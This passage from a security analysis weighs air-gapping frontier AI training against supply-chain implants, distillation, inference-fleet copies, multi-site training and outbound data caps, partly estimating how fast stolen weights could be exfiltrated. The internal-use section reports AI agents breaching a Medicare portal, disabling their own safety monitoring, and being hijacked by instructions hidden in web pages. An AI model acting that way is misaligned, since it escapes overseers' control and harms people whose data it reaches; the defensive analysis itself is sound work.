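The evidence for the most famous allegation is much weaker. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* cited unnamed sources in reporting that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found nothing malicious. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further story in 2021. The attack is technically plausible, but nobody has publicly produced an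 altered board.

Claims about AI data centers are also hard to check. Harris and Harris write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that such back doors "are known to have been installed" in Chinese transformers. The second claim is more important, and it appears to rest on a linked story from the television network CBN. Popular Information's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* repeated both claims in reporting that Elon Musk's company xAI had used Chinese components at its Colossus site. The Daily Beast article repeats the first. This coverage adds evidence that an AI company bought Chinese equipment, but none that the equipment contained an implant.

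The same article quotes Anthropic as saying in July 2025 that Chinese products in the AI supply chain had "periodically" turned out to contain "backdoors". Anthropic is well placed to know, but the quoted words do not name a product or show that a government was responsible.

CSIS's *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* argues that national security laws passed since 2014 let the Chinese state make private manufacturers insert flaws in their products or leave known ones unfixed. That is a good reason to avoid Chinese suppliers for sensitive parts, though it does not show how often the state uses this power.

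In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceiver models to prevent data theft, malicious software and disruption, according to *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), a Reuters story published by Aaj News. The story mentions no case of an implant in a transceiver. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) argues against the ban on the grounds that transceivers cannot store or analyze data and have no outside management connection, unlike the Huawei telecom equipment that US officials compare them to.

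Cignal AI's objection is fairly convincing for theft, especially at an isolated site, but less so for disruption, because a compromised transceiver can stop carrying data without being able to interpret it.

No one appears to have publicly reported finding a state's implant in an AI training cluster. That is only weak reassurance, since few people have looked and a company that found one might keep quiet. The evidence supports treating implants as a realistic threat from the most capable states, but it is not enough to estimate how many clusters already contain them.

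### Defenses and their limits

The simplest defense is to buy only from trusted suppliers. At SL5, RAND would accept hardware only if the developer made it or bought it from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues want lists of qualified manufacturers, and contracts that impose the same security requirements on subcontractors several levels down. But even a trusted supplier can have a spy on its staff, and someone can intercept its shipments.

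Trusted suppliers may also be scarce. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes an industry source as saying that nobody was making transceivers in the United States "at any volume". Cignal AI warns that China could respond to a ban on Chinese transceivers by withholding materials that other manufacturers need. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reports that by November, Microsoft and an industry group were lobbying against the ban, which was still under consideration.

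US policy is moving toward broader restrictions on foreign hardware. In July the FCC voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from Chinese companies it considers security risks (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the commission's list of restricted equipment has grown from particular suppliers to whole categories of foreign-made technology. These rules should gradually reduce the number of Chinese parts in new data centers, but a permitted part could still be compromised.

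To detect tampering, the SL5 Standard calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before its first use and at intervals afterward. An X-ray may reveal an extra chip on a circuit board, but it is much less likely to reveal a small change inside a processor with billions of transistors, and it cannot show altered firmware. Harris and Harris consider screening inadequate against a state that controls much of the supply chain.

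It is also impractical to inspect every part of a large cluster closely. Suppose an attacker alters 10 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000, and the developer takes apart 1,000 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered accelerator is about 10 percent. If the attacker altered every accelerator at the factory, any sample would include one, but inspectors might have no clean one to compare it with. Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but mainly to confirm that the security features work.

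At SL4 and above, RAND wants auditors to review the firmware source code of all hardware. It named network cards and GPUs as a large gap in this auditing. The gap is serious because GPUs hold the unencrypted weights during training and network cards carry much of the data between servers.

Using two suppliers helps most when an attacker has to defeat both products. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of delivering equipment with an implant. If data has to pass through one encryption device from each, the chance that both contain implants is 0.25 percent. But if a developer buys half its servers from each supplier, the chance that some contain implants rises to almost 10 percent. Mixing servers limits how many machines one implant can shut down, but it offers little protection against theft, since one altered machine with access to the weights might be enough to steal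 them. The two suppliers may also buy the same controller chip from ASPEED, in which case their risks are not independent.

Anti-tamper design makes equipment harder to alter and can make it erase its secrets when someone tries. It works best against interference during shipping or after installation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who changes a chip during manufacturing could bypass all its other protections. They suggest that some components could come from the US government's Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip manufacturers, but private companies can use it only if they have government contracts. Nevo, who says the government has kept some of its own anti-tamper technology secret, wants agencies to license or release more of it. Chip designers would still have to include it before production starts, so it could not protect accelerators already in use.

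A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts. Harris and Harris accept that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. In the meantime, they recommend developing a simple management controller that outsiders could audit, which is a much smaller job than replacing every foreign component. Nevo suggests a national reserve of critical AI components to deal with shutdowns. Spare transformers and cooling equipment from a different manufacturer would shorten an outage even if nobody had found the implant in advance.

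## Copies outside the isolated site: inference fleets and internal use

A thief can ignore a sealed training site if the developer keeps the same weights somewhere easier to reach. Premise 5 is that the copies people need outside the isolated site do not undo the gain from isolation. This premise is doubtful for models sold to the public and much more plausible for models a company keeps for its own research.

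### Why a model on sale exists in thousands of copies

A group of chips needs the weights in its own memory to answer a query. If each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory and each server holds eight chips, the 1-terabyte version of the example model fits on one server, with some room left for users' conversations. A company that serves the model on 100,000 chips would then have 12,500 complete copies of the weights in memory, plus the stored files that the servers load them from. It would probably spread the servers over several data centers, some owned by cloud providers, so that users get quick answers and the service survives a local failure. RAND treats this need for constant online availability as a constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its models.

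Since any copy will do, an attacker will target the one with the weakest protection. RAND lists targeting less secure copies as a separate attack method. Uber, for example, lost user data because attackers found backups of its databases in a system with weaker security than the main one. An AI developer might forget about an old checkpoint or a researcher's temporary copy.

RAND's five settings differ in how much outside connection they need.

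| Setting | Why the weights are there | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips are adjusting them | None, once data and software are inside |
| Research on trained models | Staff fine-tune and study the model | None in principle, though researchers often want outside code and data |
| Internal use | Staff and AI agents use the model in their work | Internal systems, and often the internet |
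| Public service | Customers send queries | A constant internet link |
| Customer's premises | Another organization runs the model itself | Up to the customer, who also controls the building |

Isolating only the training site may do little to improve overall security. Suppose that in a given year thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from a connected training site and an independent 20 percent chance of stealing them from the inference fleet. The chance that they succeed at least once is 28 percent. If an air gap cuts the risk at the training site to 2 percent, the total falls only to about 22 percent.

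### How long isolated training protects a model

Isolating training alone protects a model only from its first valuable checkpoint until connected copies exist. Before that checkpoint, there is little worth stealing.

The sealed site still protects any version the developer never connects to an outside network. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A developer that sold only the smaller model could keep the original in the sealed site indefinitely.

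The length of the protected period varies widely. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations to help them secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, for general use.

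Isolation stops protecting the weights when they are first copied to a connected machine, which may happen well before any outsider uses the model. If Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview in isolation, that protection would probably have ended by April, because the selected organizations presumably used the model over a network. A restricted release means fewer users and probably fewer servers, which makes the weights easier to guard, but a thief needs access to only one server.

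Suppose a training run takes six months and its checkpoints become worth stealing after four. If the developer connects the model for internal use as soon as training ends, the protected period lasts two months. If it first tests the model in isolation for two months before connecting any copy, the period lasts four.

A four-month delay could be worth about as much as the whole US lead over China, which DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put at only a few months in July. A thief who had to wait for the release would also get a model that the developer might soon replace, but would still save the cost of training it.

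Leading developers also have unreleased models that are stronger than their released ones. Isolation can protect these models as long as every copy stays off connected systems, which means isolating the developer's own use of them as well as their training. The developer also gives up the revenue it could have earned by releasing them.

### Internal use

Employees who only chat with a model need little more than a link that carries text. An AI agent that does research needs much more access, because it edits the company's code, installs software packages, starts experiments on other machines and looks up papers on the web. An attacker could put malicious code in a package, or hide instructions in a web page, and wait for the agent to find them. The attacker would then have a foothold inside the company's network, even if the weights are on a separate server. RAND includes prompts that trigger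 malicious code among its attack methods, although most of its experts said they were very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks are.

RAND exempts internal use from its strictest isolation, but the SL5 Standard moves internal use inside the isolated network. To limit the traffic leaving a Weight Enclave, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written-out reasoning from its answers. They also suggest that the strongest model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and weaker models elsewhere on the isolated network could carry it out.

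Agents on such a network could not browse the live web. The company would have to bring in papers, software packages and data through the screened staging area, and would probably keep large offline collections of them. AI research suits this arrangement better than most work, because the company already owns much of what the agents need, such as its code, training data and chips. An agent that answers customers' email could not work there, but the company could use a model it already sells for that job, since that model's weights are on connected servers anyway.

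Premise 5 is therefore strongest for a company that uses its best model mainly to automate its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect leading companies to move in this direction, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. But Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale within about two months, so companies may continue to sell models nearly as strong as their best.

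Isolating agents also prevents them from reaching outside systems, whether an attacker has manipulated them or they misbehave on their own. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Isolation would have prevented an OpenAI agent from breaking into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, a breach reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

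An air gap would not stop agents from misbehaving inside the company's network. In two other cases, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Isolated agents could still do that, and could also sabotage research.

### Distillation: what a customer can take

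A rival can also distill a model without breaking into anything. It trains its own model on the answers it gets as a customer, and the resulting model imitates some of the original's behavior with different weights.

Distillation is less useful to a rival than a stolen copy. The rival needs its own base model and enough chips to train it. Its model learns mainly the skills that the questions cover and cannot easily learn those that the developer blocks, such as advanced hacking. But distillation requires no spies, and the rival can start the day the model goes on sale.

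The answers are useful for more than direct imitation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have also tried to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against set criteria. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which produced training data on how to reason.

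In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes campaigns against versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies report that the campaigns involved billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

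Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In February it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 more, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave a much higher figure for Alibaba, according to a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

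| Accused company | When Anthropic published the figure | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million, May to July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so either the traffic rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 151 million answers would come to about 600 gigabytes of text, all sent as ordinary responses to customers. That is more than half the size of the example model's compressed weights.

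Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in accusing them. It says it identified them from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, some account data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this, but other developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded to US criticism in July by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

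Developers have had trouble keeping distillers out. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers get around this, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Lawfare describes intermediaries who create fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

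An air gap around training prevents outsiders from distilling a model before its release, but not afterward, when they can use the model that the developer chose to sell.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The three US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development strategy, and say it greatly shortens development and cuts costs. Anthropic likewise attributes the apparently rapid progress of the labs it accused "in significant part" to American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it does not show how much the resulting models improved.

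Others think distillation explains much less. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognize. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, emphasizes open development and rapid deployment, and notes that the gap between the two countries' best models narrowed dramatically in 2025.

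Anthropic's own figures complicate the case for distillation. The February report attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, one of the best known of the accused companies. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be 150 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the trillions used for pretraining. But a small set of excellent examples can matter a great deal late in training, and DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American companies.

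A more recent claim has a similar problem. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports that the US administration says Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. Moonshot was exhibiting Kimi K3 by July 18, less than six weeks after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, so if the claim is right, the distillation probably affected only the last part of training.

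Nobody appears to have published a test that would settle the question, such as training the same Chinese model with and without output from American models. The evidence supports the view that distillation saved these companies time and money but does not explain most of their progress.

There is also disagreement about how long the benefit will last. White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's reported figures have grown since then, which suggests that detection has not yet deterred the distillers.

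Distillation weakens the case for guarding the weights of a commercially available model, because a rival that can imitate much of the model has less reason to steal it. This applies even to some military uses. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes military and public security applications of Chinese models built partly by distilling Western ones, possibly without the original safeguards. A state would still want a stolen copy if it needed the model's full ability or skills that the developer blocks. Outsiders cannot distill an unreleased model because they cannot query it, so theft may be the only way to get it.

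### Whether an inference fleet is easier to defend than a research cluster

A developer might accept all this and still isolate only its training, arguing that its inference fleet is easier to defend. Many people run new code on a research cluster every day and often move checkpoints, while an inference server can run the same tested program for weeks. The server takes in and sends out text, and hardly anyone needs to log in to it. RAND's SL3 rules favor such narrow interfaces, with only simple forms of access and as little outside code as possible near the weights.

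The comparison is fair, but real fleets are more complicated. RAND cites ShellTorch, a set of flaws in a widely used model-serving program that let attackers run their own code on the server. It also cites a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. Both were in software and hardware layers that a narrow interface depends on.

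Commercial pressure also tends to give customers more access to the model. Some want to fine-tune it on their own data, or to see the probability it gave to each possible next token. Those probabilities give anyone distilling the model more information per answer. Developers often update their software to make it faster, and an attacker who gained control of the update system could reach the whole fleet at once. A large fleet also has more buildings and technicians than one training site, so there are more opportunities for bribery and tampering. Chips that keep the weights encrypted, or caps on how much data each server can send out, could remove some of these weaknesses.

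A carefully built fleet could therefore be much harder to steal from than a connected research cluster, though probably not hard enough to stop an OC5 operation. Suppose the developer in the earlier example cuts the fleet's annual risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. An air gap around training would then lower the total risk from about 15 percent to 7 percent, a reduction of about half. With the fleet's risk still at 20 percent, the air gap would remove less than a quarter of the total. A developer that could afford only one of the two measures should secure the fleet. In this example, that would cut the total risk from 28 percent to about 15 percent, while isolating training alone would cut it only to 22 percent.

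## Training across several data centers

A training run is easiest to air-gap when it fits at one site. The largest runs may not fit, because they could need more electricity than one site can supply. If two sites train one model together, they have to repeatedly exchange about as much data as the model contains, and a link that can carry this traffic could also carry stolen weights.

### Why developers split a run

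The main reason to train across several data centers is power. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expects training clusters to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, which is more than the largest US power plant can produce. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Smaller sites are easier to find. Epoch AI identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, which add up to more than 10 gigawatts.

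Chip supply is another reason to train across sites. New chips do not reach every site at once, and a company may have older ones idle elsewhere. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which accompanied Google's announcement of its latest method for training across sites, describes using two generations of Google's chips in the same run.

### What has to pass between the sites

In the usual method, called data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the weights and processes a different part of each batch of training data. It then uses that part to calculate a gradient, which lists how every weight should change. The sites average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model.

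The example model has 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so one exchange is 4 terabytes. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) take 10 seconds as a reasonable length for one training step of a 671-billion-parameter model. The table uses the same step length and shows the average line speed two sites would need in each direction.

| Time between exchanges | Training steps | Speed at 16 bits (4 terabytes) | Speed at 4 bits (1 terabyte) |
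|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 3.2 terabits per second | 800 gigabits per second |
| 1,000 seconds | 100 | 32 gigabits per second | 8 gigabits per second |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 370 megabits per second, or a courier | 93 megabits per second, or a courier |

A company that can lay its own fiber can afford even the fastest schedule. According to Epoch AI, a single pair of fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second. Epoch AI also designed a hypothetical 4,800-kilometer network joining all 23 power plant sites to train a model 36 times larger than the example. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

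Security is the harder problem. One exchange is 80 times the 50 gigabytes a year that RAND's suggested SL4 limit would allow for this model, so an outbound cap high enough to allow this traffic cannot prevent theft. An eavesdropper who had an early checkpoint and could decrypt every later gradient could calculate the finished weights.

### How low-communication training works

Sites can exchange data much less often if they use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method published in 2023. Each site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. The sites average these differences and use the average, along with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update a shared model. Every site then starts again from that model.

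If the sites exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of about 100. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on four GPUs with a small model. Synchronizing every 500 steps cut the traffic between their two machines from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so that the chips do not have to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which also lets the other sites continue training when one fails. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model and eight data centers, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for standard training.

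Intercepting this smaller amount of traffic would be no less harmful, because in this version the sites send pieces of the weights themselves. They send every piece once every 24 steps, so at 10 seconds a step, someone who could decrypt the traffic would have a complete copy of the model after four minutes.

### What the method loses, and at what scale

The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them does not fully correct this. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for reduced communication.

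The loss in model quality depends mainly on how many copies train separately. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with standard training on models of up to 10 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. At 10 billion parameters, prediction error was 0.19 percent lower than with standard training when two copies trained separately, and 0.29 percent higher with four. With eight copies, it was 3.9 percent higher for the smallest model but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size tested with that many copies.

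A small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute.

The 2026 results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model as eight separate copies. It averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for standard training. Compressing the updates to 4 bits made almost no difference to a smaller model, but compressing them to 2 bits raised its error by 32 percent. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over lines of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods.

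Other groups have trained larger models, but with less careful comparisons. The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered a method for training models of more than 100 billion parameters over slow connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the ordinary internet. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on single clusters, although the training data and methods differed.

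All of these models are far smaller than the example. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs completed over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, so the method may well work at the frontier, but the public results do not show that it does.

The experiments provide even less evidence about daily exchanges. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps between exchanges, and the original DiLoCo paper tested up to 2,000, with only a small drop in performance at 500. An exchange every 1,000 seconds, or 100 steps, is well within the tested range. A daily exchange would leave a gap of 8,640 steps, more than four times the longest gap tested.

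### The one-facility rule and the dispute over encrypted links

The SL5 Standard requires each Weight Enclave to be in "a single physical facility" and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. A facility may include more than one building. Thiergart and colleagues also set rules for encrypted enclave traffic between buildings, which must run through physically protected cable routes. A campus of neighboring halls might therefore count as one facility, but two campuses in different states clearly would not.

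Training updates would exceed an enclave's outbound cap, so staff would have to carry them between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules, or may need very different methods. They speculate that developers could spread reinforcement learning over several sites and synchronize the gradients once a day by carrying drives between them.

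The drives pose a small problem on one trip, but it grows over a whole training run. Two sites that swapped updates daily for 100 days would send 200 shipments, each containing an update as large as the model. If the developer followed RAND's SL5 rule that no storage device may hold more than a hundredth of the weights, every shipment would need 100 devices. Training would also have to pause until the drives arrived or continue without the update. Pausing for six hours a day would take up a quarter of the run.

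A secure long-distance line would avoid all this, but Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several encryption devices in series could protect such a line from a state. They require pairs of devices from different manufacturers between offices and data centers, but these protect code and results, not bulk weights. The draft also leaves open whether the commercial standard for these devices is good enough. Developers with government contracts could use devices that meet a stricter NSA standard.

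One argument for allowing the link is that an attacker would have to defeat two unrelated products. Another is that couriers and drives have their own risks. A bribed courier could copy a drive, although the copy would be useless without the key. The main argument against the link is that a spy can record traffic from a fiber unnoticed and decrypt it later with a stolen key or a newly discovered flaw. The intelligence specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed also distrusted such links.

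The cautious view is more convincing for weights than for ordinary research traffic because training links carry so much data. If the encryption on a training link failed for a few minutes, the whole model could leak, but the same failure at a capped boundary would expose very little. A developer worried mainly about OC4 operations might reasonably accept the link, while one that expects OC5 operations has good reason to keep the run on one campus until someone can show that the encryption holds.

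Low-communication training would still make an encrypted link more practical. The encryption devices would have to handle tens of gigabits per second instead of terabits, and the run could tolerate a device that shuts down the link when it detects a fault. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) ran simulations with a tiny model and found that missing 2 percent of the exchanges had no clear effect on the result.

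### Whether one campus can hold a frontier run

Some companies already train across buildings or sites. According to Epoch AI, Google split its Gemini 2.5 run across several nearby data center buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft is building a network of large data centers in different regions so that it can train models across them.

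Epoch AI nonetheless expects companies to prefer to train on a single campus as long as they can get enough power there. Long-distance links add points of failure, complicate the software and require permits in several states. In *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center*, Miller (2026) likewise expects distributed computing to supplement the huge clusters used for frontier training, not replace them.

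In late 2025 one campus was enough to train a frontier model. Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, among the largest, had computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 days at the Atlanta site would provide about five times the computing used to train Grok 4, a newer model whose training run was then the largest known.

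That fivefold margin may not last. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach about ten times Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. If Lee's forecasts hold and computing use keeps growing at that rate, the margin will shrink to about twofold by the end of 2027, and a developer would need nearly half of the largest campus for one run.

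Developers can respond by building larger campuses. One in Wyoming is designed to grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. For now, a developer can probably still train a frontier model under the one-facility rule, but it cannot add its other campuses to the same run, so it might have to train a smaller model or wait longer.

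### Whether reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips generate attempts at practice tasks, which software then scores. These chips only need to receive new weights occasionally and send back text, so they do not have to exchange gradients. Epoch AI notes that the weights used to generate attempts are often two to five updates old. The INTELLECT-2 project trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with help from more than 800 nodes, using four times as much computing to generate attempts as to train on them.

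This removes much of the need for fast links, but every site that writes attempts still needs a full copy of the weights. Under the SL5 Standard, each of these sites would have to be an enclave and receive new weights by courier. If the weights arrived once a day and could be at most five updates old, each update would have to take about five hours.

The volume of generated text is also a problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the output of a current GPU running a 671-billion-parameter model at up to 10,000 tokens per second, with each token taking about 2 bytes. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would generate about 170 terabytes a day. Even a tenth of that would be four times the size of the example model's weights, and far too much for an outbound cap.

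It may therefore be better for each enclave to generate its own attempts, train on them, and exchange only its weight changes, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. Updates in reinforcement learning can take longer than pretraining steps because the model has to finish its attempts first. If each update took five minutes, enclaves that exchanged weight changes once a day would make 288 updates between exchanges, which is within the range that researchers have tested for DiLoCo. But those tests covered pretraining, so a developer would have to check that the method works equally well for reinforcement learning.

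A developer could pretrain the model on its largest campus, carry the pretrained weights to other enclaves once, and spread only the reinforcement learning across them. Each additional enclave would need its own guards, vetted staff and inspected hardware, and would hold another complete copy of the model that a thief could target.

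## Partial isolation: checkpoint vaults, capped connections and isolated final stages

A developer that cannot disconnect a whole training run, or does not want to pay for it, can isolate part of it. Premise 6 of the argument for an air gap is that nothing cheaper achieves most of the same protection. Three partial measures put that premise to the test:

- A checkpoint vault keeps saved copies of the weights on storage with no network connection. It protects copies that nobody is using.
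- An outbound cap leaves the system connected but limits how much data can leave. It protects the weights because of their size, but not small secrets.
- With an isolated final stage, the developer starts the run on a connected cluster and finishes it in a sealed hall. This protects only what the model learns in the sealed hall.

The outbound cap comes closest to replacing an air gap.

### Checkpoint vaults

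Suppose the example model trains for 100 days and the software saves a 4-terabyte checkpoint every hour. That makes 2,400 checkpoints, or 9.6 petabytes. The developer needs the latest few online in case of a crash, but staff could move one older checkpoint a week to offline drives and delete the rest. An intruder would then find a few copies instead of thousands, and the developer would be less likely to forget one on a poorly defended server.

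However, the copies left online are the newest and best. The chips also hold the current weights in working memory throughout the run, and a vault cannot protect those. A vault is more useful after the run, for models that the developer has retired or has not yet decided to release. It also limits the damage from sabotage, because engineers can restart from an offline copy if an intruder corrupts the online ones.

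The main new risk of a vault comes from the people who handle its drives. Encrypting the drives and storing the keys elsewhere would make a single stolen drive useless. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy of the weights, and a developer could apply the same rule to withdrawals from the vault. A vault is a sensible addition to other defenses, but it cannot replace an air gap around training.

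### How long a cap delays a thief

RAND's suggested SL4 cap of 5 percent a year would let out 50 gigabytes of the 1-terabyte version of the example model each year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to leave. RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month would let a full copy out in 20 months, but people review each of those transfers, and the SL4 cap on network connections still applies.

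These times shrink if the thief needs less data, and RAND's planning size for this model is at most 400 gigabytes, a tenth of its size in memory. One reason a thief might need less is that many models consist of partly separate "experts", only some of which process each token. RAND thinks that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

Compression is the other reason. Developers need compressed models to run efficiently, but a thief can compress a copy much further and repair it later with some extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100. In the paper's main test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed 16-fold lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The 100-fold figure is less certain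 for large models because it is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well the models performed afterward.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 50 GB a year | Time at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 4 TB | 80 years | 6 years 8 months |
| All weights at 4 bits | 1 TB | 20 years | 20 months |
| RAND's planning size (upper limit) | 400 GB | 8 years | 8 months |
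| A quarter of the 4-bit weights, or all weights compressed 16 times | 250 GB | 5 years | 5 months |
| All weights compressed 100 times | 40 GB | Under 10 months | 24 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole allowance, which is pessimistic because legitimate work also needs some of it. They could be too optimistic if the developer keeps copies in several protected setups, which RAND allows. If ten setups each had their own 50-gigabyte allowance, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different tenth of the model from each and get the full terabyte in two years. A shared allowance would prevent this, but each setup could then send out much less.

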